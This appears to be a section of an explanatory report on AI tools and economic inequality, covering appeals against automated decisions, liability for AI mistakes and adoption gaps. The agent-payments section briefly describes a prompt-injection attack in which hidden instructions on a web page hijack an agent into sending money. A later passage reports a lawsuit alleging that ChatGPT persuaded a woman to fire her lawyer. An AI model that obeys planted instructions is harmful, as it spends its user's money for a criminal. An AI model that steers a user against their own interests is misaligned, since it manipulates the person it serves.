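These parents did appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019. By then the national ombudsman had criticised the authority, and a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had pursued the matter for several years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

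In all three countries, individual appeals helped some people, but journalists, public inquiries and court cases that affected everyone stopped the practice. A household with a good lawyer could have escaped its own debt much sooner. Households without one had to wait for somebody else to take up the issue, and most had to pay in the meantime.

### Denied health insurance claims

The best current figures on how often people contest decisions come from US health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied 19 percent of claims for care from providers in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in every thousand.

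Insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that people appealed. The published counts give 63 percent, perhaps because the government withholds very small numbers. Customers who lose an appeal can sometimes ask an independent reviewer to decide, and they did so at least 5,881 times, or after about 4 percent of failed appeals. KFF also cites a study of cancer genetic tests in four states, where independent reviewers overturned 30 percent of the denials they reviewed.

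These figures overstate how often people give up on money they are owed. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 percent concerned medical necessity. A rejected duplicate may cost the patient nothing. In a 2023 KFF survey of people who had had a problem with their insurance, one in ten had filed a formal appeal, compared with three in a thousand in the figures above.

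People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate among other denials would be lower. But if even 1 percent of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be about 850,000 errors, roughly nine times the number that insurers reversed on appeal.

The federal data have no breakdown by income, so they can't show whether poorer customers appeal less. Knowledge of the right to an independent review doesn't simply rise with income. In KFF's survey, 45 percent of people on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, knew about it, compared with 34 percent of those with marketplace plans and 58 percent of those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. About half of all respondents weren't sure whether they had this right.

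The data also don't show how many denials came from software. Insurers already process claims with automated systems, but the public knows little about how these work. The US government is testing AI for decisions about whether traditional Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance.

### AI tools that write appeals

Several services now use AI to read a denial letter, compare it with the insurance policy and draft an appeal, and some are free. KFF expects such tools to help patients and doctors with appeals. The tools mainly help with the third step, assembling the appeal. In the invented example above, suppose a free tool raises each household's chance of completing that step to 90 percent. The poorer household's chance of completing all five steps then rises from 7 to 16 percent, and the richer household's from 62 to 69 percent.

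The poorer household's chance more than doubles, but the gap between the two households only narrows from 55 percentage points to 54. A drafting tool can't help someone who never saw the letter or who has to accept a bad settlement this week to pay the rent. Letting people keep their benefits during an appeal would help with the second problem.

There is little good evidence on whether these tools help the people who appealed least. KFF's figures cover 2024, when such tools were new, and don't show who wrote each appeal. A company's own success rate would also be a poor guide, because it leaves out people who never started an appeal. The closest evidence is the rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers, which was larger among plaintiffs who paid the court fee than among those too poor to pay it. If appeals follow the same pattern, the tools will first help people who have some money but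 not enough for a lawyer.

Tools for doctors may do more for poor patients, because a clinic that appeals automatically doesn't need the patient to notice the denial. But clinics in poor areas would need to have the tools, and Amirfar expects those clinics to be among the last to get them.

### Rights to explanation and human review

EU residents have the broadest rights of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally bars fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has agreed. When a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. National laws that permit automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

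The EU's top court has strengthened these rights. In 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. But an institution may still avoid the GDPR's main rule by having an official make the final decision, as Dutch officials did with childcare benefits.

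The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision, even if a person makes the final decision. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

In the US, new rules in California and Colorado both take effect on 1 January 2027, so residents can't use them yet.

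| Rules | Decisions covered | Explanation | Human review | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Serious decisions made by software alone | On request | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | Covered, but national law can permit automation |
| California | Decisions by larger businesses without real human involvement | On request | An appeal to a person or a chance to opt out, with exceptions | Not covered |
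| Colorado | Decisions that software materially influences | Within 30 days of a bad outcome | If commercially reasonable | Listed, with exclusions |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) confirms that the state's rules on automated decisions start in January. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the rules apply to companies with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and to smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling it. They cover finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits. A company must tell people before it uses automated decision software, and must let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the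 AI Business Landscape* notes that employers and colleges need not offer an opt-out for some uses in hiring, work assignments and admissions, provided they don't discriminate unlawfully.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It applies to companies of any size, even if their software only advises a human. When a decision goes against someone, the company must explain in plain language, without being asked, what part the software played and how to request a review. This should help people who would never have asked. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. People can also correct wrong facts about themselves, but not the software's scores or predictions.

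The exclusions in Colorado's law matter for poorer people. The law covers decisions about public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so a system like Michigan's might fall outside it. It applies to organisations "doing business" in Colorado, so it may not cover every government office. Most health insurers and hospitals are exempt from its main requirements, but hospitals that use such software to decide who gets financial help must still explain the decision and say how to ask for a review.

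Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the US privacy group EPIC criticises this and the number of exempt industries. The legislature assumed enforcement would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee in the budget year to June 2027, though the law applies for only half of that year. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wants a delay of at least 12 months because companies will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect.

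Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the Colorado law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

### Would human decisions be fairer?

Human officials also make mistakes, and poorer people may be less likely to contest those too. The low rate of insurance appeals covers every kind of denial, so it can't be blamed on AI. Evidence that an automated system makes errors doesn't show that people would be better off with a human one. Showing that requires comparing the whole systems, including how each corrects its mistakes.

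Suppose richer people contest half of the wrong decisions they receive, poorer people contest one in 20, and 80 percent of these appeals succeed. The table shows what share of all decisions would still be wrong after the appeals.

| Wrong at first | Still wrong, richer people | Still wrong, poorer people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 3.6 points |
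| 20% | 12.0% | 19.2% | 7.2 points |

If software cut the error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, it would also halve the difference in how often rich and poor people are left with a wrong decision, even if appealing became no easier. Poorer people would gain more because they depend more on the first decision being right, and an inaccurate system would hurt them more for the same reason. The objection is therefore sound, and whether automation helps or harms poorer people depends largely on its accuracy.

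In Michigan, the software's findings were wrong almost twice as often when it acted alone as when staff were involved, but the error rate with staff was still very bad, at 44 percent. This is only a rough comparison, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases and started from the same faulty alerts. In the Netherlands, people made the final decisions and judges approved them, so more human involvement would not by itself have protected the parents.

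Automation also makes it cheaper to check people, so far more can be checked. Before Robodebt, Australian officials carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 a week, so it would have wronged more people than the old system even if its error rate had been much lower. Insurance claims have to be decided anyway, so for them the error rate is a fairer measure than the number of people wronged.

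A good test would randomly assign similar cases to software or officials, then count the errors that remain after appeals in each income group. It would also record whether an institution that loses an appeal corrects similar cases. Software tends to repeat a mistake in the same form, which should make the other cases easier to find. Tribunals ruled against income averaging from 2017, but Australia's welfare department kept issuing debts based on it for more than two years.

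## Who pays when an AI tool is wrong

When nobody catches an AI mistake in time, the person who used the tool usually bears the loss. In the overtime example, the household pays the penalty and interest, and the company behind the chatbot pays nothing. Some laws and guarantees shift such losses to a provider, bank, merchant or insurer, but they mostly cover purchases and physical harm, and rarely bad financial advice.

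Other people's AI mistakes can also be expensive. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes a lawyer who estimates that employment claims cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend when the plaintiff has no lawyer, an increase she mostly associates with AI use. In one case, lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for dealing with a self-represented plaintiff's fake citations and repetitive filings. The judge awarded about $66,000, so the lawyers or their client had to bear the rest, and taxpayers paid for the court's time.

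### What the terms of service promise

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. None of the six companies promised accurate answers, and all made users responsible for the output. This was true even for paying users, who may get a better model.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, require users to check answers before relying on them. Subscription payments are non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. OpenAI excludes indirect losses and limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees for the service, whichever is greater. The limit is $100 for a free user, $240 for someone who has spent a year on the $20 monthly plan and $1,200 for someone who has spent a year on the $100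 plan. A user who receives a tax penalty because of a wrong answer might not recover even that much, because OpenAI could argue that the penalty is an indirect loss. Users must generally take disputes to arbitration or a small claims court.

Courts may not enforce all of these terms. Pandit and colleagues consider them potentially unfair under EU consumer law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that US courts may reject a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user. But someone has to bring the case, which is hard for a household that has just lost its savings.

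A business whose own chatbot misinforms its customers has a weaker defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger would probably have had no claim against the airline if ChatGPT had made the same mistake.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose an AI agent buys a non-refundable $900 flight for the wrong date. US payment rules treat this very differently from theft.

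Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer who promptly reports a stolen debit card loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after two business days, and customers who ignore their statements for more than 60 days can lose more. Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a payment also counts as unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the customer into handing over the card. But a customer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable for any overspending until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's payments.

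The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats an AI agent like the relative and presents the matter as largely settled. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that other lawyers and a banking association consider it open, because regulators have not said whether an agent counts as a "person" with authority to pay. Chargeflow has an interest in the subject because it sells merchants help with payment disputes. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation, so Goodwin's interpretation seems more likely to prevail. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), nevertheless warns banks that they could have to pay for agents' mistakes.

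Credit cards give the customer more protection. A customer can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin says the merchant usually bears the loss if the dispute succeeds. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the loss on to the AI agent's provider, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. A struggling shopkeeper may therefore pay for a mistake made by a rich customer's agent.

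| What happened to the $900 | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief spent it, and the customer reported this within two business days | Customer loses at most $50 | Customer loses at most $50 |
| The customer's own agent bought the wrong flight | Customer probably loses $900 | Customer may win a dispute, in which case the merchant loses |

Poorer people are less likely to have a credit card, so they are more exposed to mistakes by AI agents. A debit payment also leaves the account at once, and the rent may be due before anyone resolves the dispute.

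Companies are also making users more responsible for mistakes. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what an AI agent's provider does but add no new dispute procedure. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November, make users responsible for purchases by its agents and direct them to report errors to their bank or payment provider. The bank may then reply that the customer authorised the agent.

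The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows agents to make binding contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also lets a person cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and companies can't remove this right through their terms. However, the act refers to an error that a person makes when dealing with somebody else's agent, such as a shop's automated checkout, so it may not help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

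A criminal could also hijack an agent by hiding instructions to send money in a web page the agent visits. The customer authorised the agent but not the payment, and the criminal never obtained the card, so it's unclear whether a bank would treat this as fraud.

American Express plans to cover some of these losses, Fortune (2026) reported in April. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will refund a purchase that differs from what the customer approved, along with other reasonable costs. The protection covers only purchases made by AI agents registered with the company, on US credit cards that it issues itself, and customers must first try to return the item. The company may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel.

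Such a guarantee works best for people who give precise instructions. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as requested but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer would probably get no refund from American Express unless they had specified a longer connection.

### What EU product liability covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive also drops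 the old €500 threshold for property damage, which helps people with small losses. A company can't use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and damage to the defective product itself. It covers financial losses that follow from physical harm, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who received wrong tax advice, bad loan terms or a low price for a bike. It also does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

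Harmful medical advice from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's top court considered the case of a woman who left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health tip mistakenly said hours instead of minutes. The court decided that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could make the same argument, while a patient could reply that the software itself malfunctioned by generating the advice.

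National contract and negligence laws may still allow claims for financial losses, but they vary by country. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, finds that existing EU rules give little guidance on how consumers, providers and traders should share the cost of an agent's mistake.

### Insurance for companies and households

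Companies can buy insurance against AI errors. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI companies that guarantee their products' performance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses whose customers sue over a faulty AI tool. It pays only if the tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected, so it might not cover a chatbot that has always got 15 percent of answers wrong. Ordinary business insurance may now cover less, because since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI.

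No comparable policy seems to be widely available to households. Home insurance typically covers events such as fire and theft, and would not pay a tax penalty. An insurer would find it hard to price such a policy without knowing how often households' AI tools fail. It would also find it hard to check whether the tool or the user made the mistake.

The closest substitutes are guarantees for particular tasks. The guarantee for TurboTax, a tax program, covers penalties and interest caused by the software's calculation errors, but not those caused by wrong information the user enters. Richer households also get some protection from the professionals they hire. If an accountant negligently misses the overtime error, the client can claim compensation, and the accountant's insurance may pay it.

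### Six ways to shift the cost

Each remedy below changes at least one term in the earlier formula for the value of an AI tool. In that formula, *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the chance of catching it, *c* is the cost of checking, and *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

| Remedy | What it changes | Relevant evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider liability | Lowers *L* for users, may lower *p* | Limits on consumers' losses from electronic payments | Higher prices or fewer free services |
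| Guaranteed refunds | Lowers *L* | Rainfall insurance in Ghana | Exclusions and false claims |
| Confirmation before costly actions | Raises *d*, slightly raises *c* | Mixed results from clinical warnings | People approve without understanding |
| Free human review | Lowers *c*, raises *d* | Free tax preparation | Expensive and slow |
| Subsidised stronger models | Lowers *p*, improves bargaining | Model tests and Project Deal | Public cost, and the models soon fall behind |
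| Training | Raises *d*, may lower *c* and *p* | A small, inconclusive experiment in Texas | Takes time that poorer people may lack |

**Liability and refunds.** Consider again the agent that renegotiates loans, gaining $500 in 95 percent of cases and losing $5,000 in the rest. Suppose its provider has to repay the $5,000 whenever the agent fails, and adds the average cost, 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, to its price. *L* falls from $5,500 to $500, the gain that the household missed, so the average value is

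V = 500 − 250 − 0.05 × 500 = $225

This case is the same as before, except that the household can now lose only $250 instead of $5,000. The table shows what the agent is worth to each household, again using logarithmic utility. The last column assumes that paperwork and false claims raise the cost of the guarantee to $350.

| Household's wealth | No guarantee | Guarantee costs $250 | Guarantee costs $350 |
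|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | −$81 | $224 | $124 |
| $100,000 | $218 | $225 | $125 |

The guarantee makes the agent worthwhile for the poorer household even at the higher price, but the richer household would rather not buy the guarantee. A law requiring everyone to buy it would leave the richer household $93 worse off per task. If the guarantee were optional, it might mainly attract people with the riskiest loans, which would raise its price.

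Experience with electronic payments suggests that limits on liability can help a technology spread. The CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, says a 1978 law that limited consumers' losses gave them the confidence to pay electronically. The CBA's claim is a historical judgment rather than the result of a controlled test, but in the Ghana experiment, people also took more risks when insurance protected them from the worst losses.

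The strongest reason to limit provider liability is to protect free services. A provider can't charge free users an extra $250 and keep the service free, so it might stop offering them risky tasks. Strom reports that New York legislators were considering a ban on AI legal advice in March 2026, and that an insurer had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled claim. A ban would protect some people from bad advice, but it would also prevent the cleaner with the eviction notice from getting legal help from a chatbot. Making providers liable for agents' costly transactions, but not for every answer, would put fewer free services at risk, though it would leave most losses from bad advice uncompensated.

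A free confirmation prompt would make the loan agent worthwhile for the household with $6,000 if it caught 15 percent of the agent's errors before they caused any loss. But a prompt only helps with errors that the user recognises. Someone may notice a flight on the wrong date but miss a bad clause in a loan. The Kenyan clinical officers often ignored good warnings despite their medical training, so a tired customer may well approve a purchase without reading the details.

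Confirmation can also weaken the user's legal position, because it creates a record of approval that a merchant can use to contest a later complaint. Prompts would protect users better if users who approved a purchase kept their right to a refund for errors they could not reasonably have seen.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let people choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some or none. According to Chargeflow, they would choose when they first use the agent and could change their choice later. A provider with a conflict of interest would always have to disclose it and ask for confirmation. These rules exclude financial services, so they may not apply to the loan agent. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the member states have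 yet to take positions.

For now, premium customers are getting some of the safest ways to pay first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Users must approve each payment with a biometric check, such as a face scan.

**Human review.** In the earlier example, a free check that caught 80 percent of errors made the loan agent worth $379 to the household with $6,000. The US already has a similar service for taxes, called Volunteer Income Tax Assistance. Trained volunteers prepare returns for people on low and moderate incomes and have someone check them before filing. A service like this for AI advice would have to focus on expensive decisions and respond before people sign.

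The EU proposal would also guarantee access to human customer service, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). That could help people get a refund, but a customer service worker is unlikely to check their tax return or loan contract. The rights to human review described earlier don't provide that check either, because they apply to decisions that institutions make about people.

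Subsidies for stronger models would help most where free models still make serious mistakes or bargain against better ones. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that items sold for an average of $24.18 when a strong agent sold to a weak one, compared with $18.63 when both agents were strong. The two groups may have traded different items, so the weak agent may not account for the whole difference.

At list prices, a $20 monthly plan for ten million households would cost $2.4 billion a year. Governments might negotiate a discount, but they would have to keep upgrading the plan as better models appeared. A subsidy would also be wasted on people whose free model already does what they need, or who can't tell which of an AI's suggestions to follow.

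Training people with a short checklist costs far less than a subscription, but the Texas experiment with a roadmap is only weak evidence that a checklist would help them catch errors. Training is also hardest to fit in for people who work long hours, and it doesn't reimburse them for the $5,000 they lose if they still miss a mistake.

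## Whether these differences add up to a wider economic gap

Richer households could use AI more, and more effectively, without the economic gap growing much. Use, gains per use, wages and wealth can move in different directions, and AI can affect the wages of people who never use a chatbot and the value of their shares.

A gap in AI use does not by itself show whether AI widens the economic gap, because the gain per user can also differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of richer households use AI and each gains $400 a year from it, while 40 percent of poorer households use it and each gains $800 because they had no adviser before. The average gain across all households in each group, including those that don't use AI, would be $280 for the richer group and $320 for the poorer one. If poorer users also gained $400, their group's average would be only $160.

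An income gap can also grow in dollars while shrinking as a ratio. If AI adds $1,000 to an income of $150,000 and $300 to one of $25,000, the difference grows by $700, but the ratio falls from 6.00 to 5.97.

### A two-year head start

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. A logistic curve describes this pattern. If t is the number of years since half of the earlier group adopted AI, the share of that group using it is

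F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8t))

At a rate of 0.8, use initially grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Suppose a second group follows the same curve two years later, so its share is F(t − 2).

| Years since half the earlier group adopted | Earlier group | Later group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16.8% | 3.9% | 12.9 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 16.8% | 33.2 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 38.0 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 69.0% | 22.7 |
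| 5 | 98.2% | 91.7% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 1.4 |

The gap peaks at 38 points and falls to 6.5 points four years later, so the divide could look serious or almost gone depending on when it is surveyed.

But everyone in the later group adopts AI two years after their counterpart in the earlier group and never makes up those two years of use. The area between the two curves is therefore two years per person. The growth rate doesn't affect this total, because slower growth makes the gap smaller but longer-lasting. If only 70 percent of each group ever adopted AI, the average loss would be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 years per person.

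Real data so far cover only the early part of the adoption curve. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses web browsing data from US households' home computers. In late 2023, 7.1 percent of low-income and 12.0 percent of high-income households had ever used ChatGPT. A year later the figures were 13.3 and 20.3 percent, so low-income households were just under a year behind.

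Blank and colleagues describe this as a widening divide with little sign of convergence. The gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points, but the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.5. In the example above, the gap also widens for years before the later group catches up completely, so these data can't show whether the divide will last. The data also leave out phones.

### What people do with the early gains

Suppose AI is worth $500 a year to each user, and one group adopts it two years after another. If everyone spends that money as it comes, the later group ends up having received $1,000 less per person, and that gap stays the same.

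A head start alone gives a lasting but limited advantage. If both groups invest the money at 5 percent, the earlier group's lead keeps growing in dollars. As a percentage, the lead eventually settles at about 10 percent, because two years of growth at 5 percent adds 10.25 percent.

The ratio keeps growing only if the earlier group also earns a higher return. A dollar invested at 7 percent becomes $3.87 after 20 years, compared with $2.19 at 4 percent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses such differences in returns to explain why wealth becomes concentrated. Returns in the simulation typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, and a household keeps 92 percent of its advantage each year, so the advantage halves in about eight years. The richest 1 percent end up with about 24 percent of all wealth. An AI tool that raised a household's investment returns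 every year might have a similar effect, but one that saved an hour of paperwork would not.

So far, people seem to take much of the gain from using AI at home as free time, which is valuable but doesn't accumulate like savings. To separate ChatGPT's effect from that of events such as losing a job, Blank and colleagues used households' browsing in 2021 to predict which ones would adopt it. They estimate that adopters spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones, such as those for education and job search. From this they infer that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at productive online tasks. That range depends on an economic model, because the browsing data don't show what people got done.

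People can also reinvest by learning. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on AI did well at the task even if they made little effort, but did substantially better in the follow-up without AI only if they had also worked hard. Since participants chose how hard to work, this difference may partly reflect motivation. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically build skill by using AI for years.

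Poorer users may be more inclined to invest their gains. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that people in lower-income regions more often see AI as a tool for learning and starting businesses, while those in richer countries more often see it as a way to manage their lives or change themselves. But people may not manage to do what they hope to, especially if they lack the money to start a business.

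### Telephones, smartphones and the internet

In rich countries, income gaps in owning a telephone or smartphone narrowed greatly as prices fell and most households got one. This took much of a century for telephones and little more than a decade for smartphones. Differences in the quality of devices and connections lasted longer. For example, a family may own a smartphone but have no computer or fast home connection, which makes it harder to write a job application.

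In 2003, the researchers van Dijk and Hacker predicted that gaps in internet access could narrow while gaps in skills and use grew. The argument about AI is much the same, with model tiers and error correction in place of internet skills.

The best direct comparison with the internet uses education instead of income. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared each country's AI use in 2025 with its internet use in the year when about the same share of people were online. In Spain, 38 percent of people used AI in 2025, with rates of 51 percent among the most educated and 20 percent among the least educated. In 2003, 37 percent used the internet, with rates of 71 percent among the most educated and 15 percent among the least educated.

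Across 16 European countries, the median education gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The difference is partly because more Europeans now have degrees. Watanabe could match only seven or eight countries in ways that took education levels into account, and in those the AI gap was only about 10 to 11 points smaller than the internet gap. The ratio between the education groups was also smaller for AI in most countries, but that result did not hold in every check.

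Newer technologies don't always spread more equally. Internet banking came after the internet, yet its education gap was not clearly smaller in percentage points, and the ratio between education groups was larger in 12 of 15 countries. The comparison with AI also leaves out most of northern and western Europe, where the internet spread too early to be matched. It suggests that AI use is starting out more equally in some countries, but it doesn't measure what people gain from it.

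### Why wage and wealth inequality can move apart

The International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* asks what happens when firms use AI to do tasks that workers do now. It uses survey data on the jobs, pay and wealth of 28,588 UK employees from 2016 to 2020. In the model, capital, meaning machines and software, can do a share α of the tasks in each kind of work, and people do the rest. The wage for a group of workers is

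w = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

where Y is the economy's total output, η is the weight of that group's work in output and l is the amount of labour. AI raises α, which lowers the wage, but it also raises Y, which increases it.

Suppose output rises by 10.6 percent. If α rises from 0.40 to 0.50 for a well-paid group, its wage falls by 8 percent, because (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.40) × 1.106 = 0.92. If α rises only from 0.40 to 0.41 for a poorly paid group, its wage rises by 9 percent. These values of α are invented, but the larger increase for the well-paid group reflects the survey, in which about 60 percent of workers near the top of the income distribution have jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent near the bottom.

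Wealth inequality rises because firms need more capital and the supply doesn't fully keep up, so returns increase. High earners own most of the capital and keep more of their wealth in shares. For the best-paid workers in the model, the extra investment income more than makes up for lower wages.

The table shows the predicted changes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything.

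| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI on the same scale, 2014–2048 | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers' remaining tasks more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

The size of these effects depends on assumptions about the future. The first two AI scenarios assume that capital's share of income will rise by 5.5 percentage points, as it did during the earlier wave of automation. In the last scenario, the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent, as the price of industrial robots did. Firms then adopt more AI because replacing an expensive worker saves more money, and capital's share rises by 10.2 points.

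The model also assumes that workers can't change occupation or become unemployed, and that AI creates no new occupations. More importantly, it leaves out households' own use of AI, so wealth inequality would rise in the model even if every household used the same chatbot and caught the same mistakes. The model therefore supports the prediction of a wider gap, but not the explanation that lags in adoption and unequal error correction cause it.

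In this model, a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue shared equally among households, lowers the wealth Gini by 3.74 points but cuts output by 26.9 percent, leaving it about 12 percent lower than before AI. The tax applies to all capital, so it also discourages investment unrelated to AI, and a narrower tax might reduce output less.

### Newer models

Later papers agree more about wealth than about wages. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), another IMF paper, finds that highly skilled workers gain most because their work complements AI, which would widen wage inequality. It also predicts that older households with assets will gain at the expense of younger ones that depend on wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that income from AI will be more concentrated than income from other capital, because successful software can spread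 almost instantly and a few companies may take most of the market.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that earnings may shift from workers to the owners of companies that build or use AI. According to a figure quoted by E-Commerce Times, the richest 1 percent of US households held 31.7 percent of household wealth in late 2025, the highest share the Federal Reserve has recorded. The figure doesn't show how much AI contributed to that share.

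The gains from AI are already large worldwide. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the time that AI saves at about $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 percent of GDP. But they find that a small group of professionals accounts for most AI use in developing economies, and that countries where English is not an official language face an extra barrier.

Wage gaps could still widen later even if AI helps weaker workers most in experiments. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies, seven of which found that AI narrowed differences between workers and three that it widened them. In the paper's model, the same tool could do both as it improves. In a simple version, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks.

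Suppose a stronger worker has skills of 9 and 4 at two tasks, and a weaker worker has skills of 4 and 1. An AI tool can do the first task, and each worker uses it only if it does that task better than they can.

| Tool's skill at the first task | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
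| 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

At first, the tool helps only the weaker worker, so the gap shrinks. Once the tool is better than both workers at the first task, the gap grows because the stronger worker is still better at the second. If that second task is checking the AI's work, better drafting tools alone could widen the gap in output. But the ratio of the stronger worker's output to the weaker worker's stays lower than it was without the tool, and a tool that also did the checking could close the gap completely.

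Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the tool is better than they are. The Kenyan business owners who lost money by following AI advice show that this isn't always true.

### When one loss could become a trap

In a poverty trap, being poor prevents people from doing what would make them less poor. An AI mistake could create one if it left a household unable to risk using the tool again.

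The loan-renegotiation agent described earlier usually gains $500 but loses $5,000 one time in 20. A household needs more than about $6,700 to justify the risk, so one with $8,000 uses the agent. If the agent fails, that household has $3,000 left and should stop using it, so it misses the gains it could have expected from later tasks. After the same loss, a household with $100,000 still has $95,000 and keeps using the agent.

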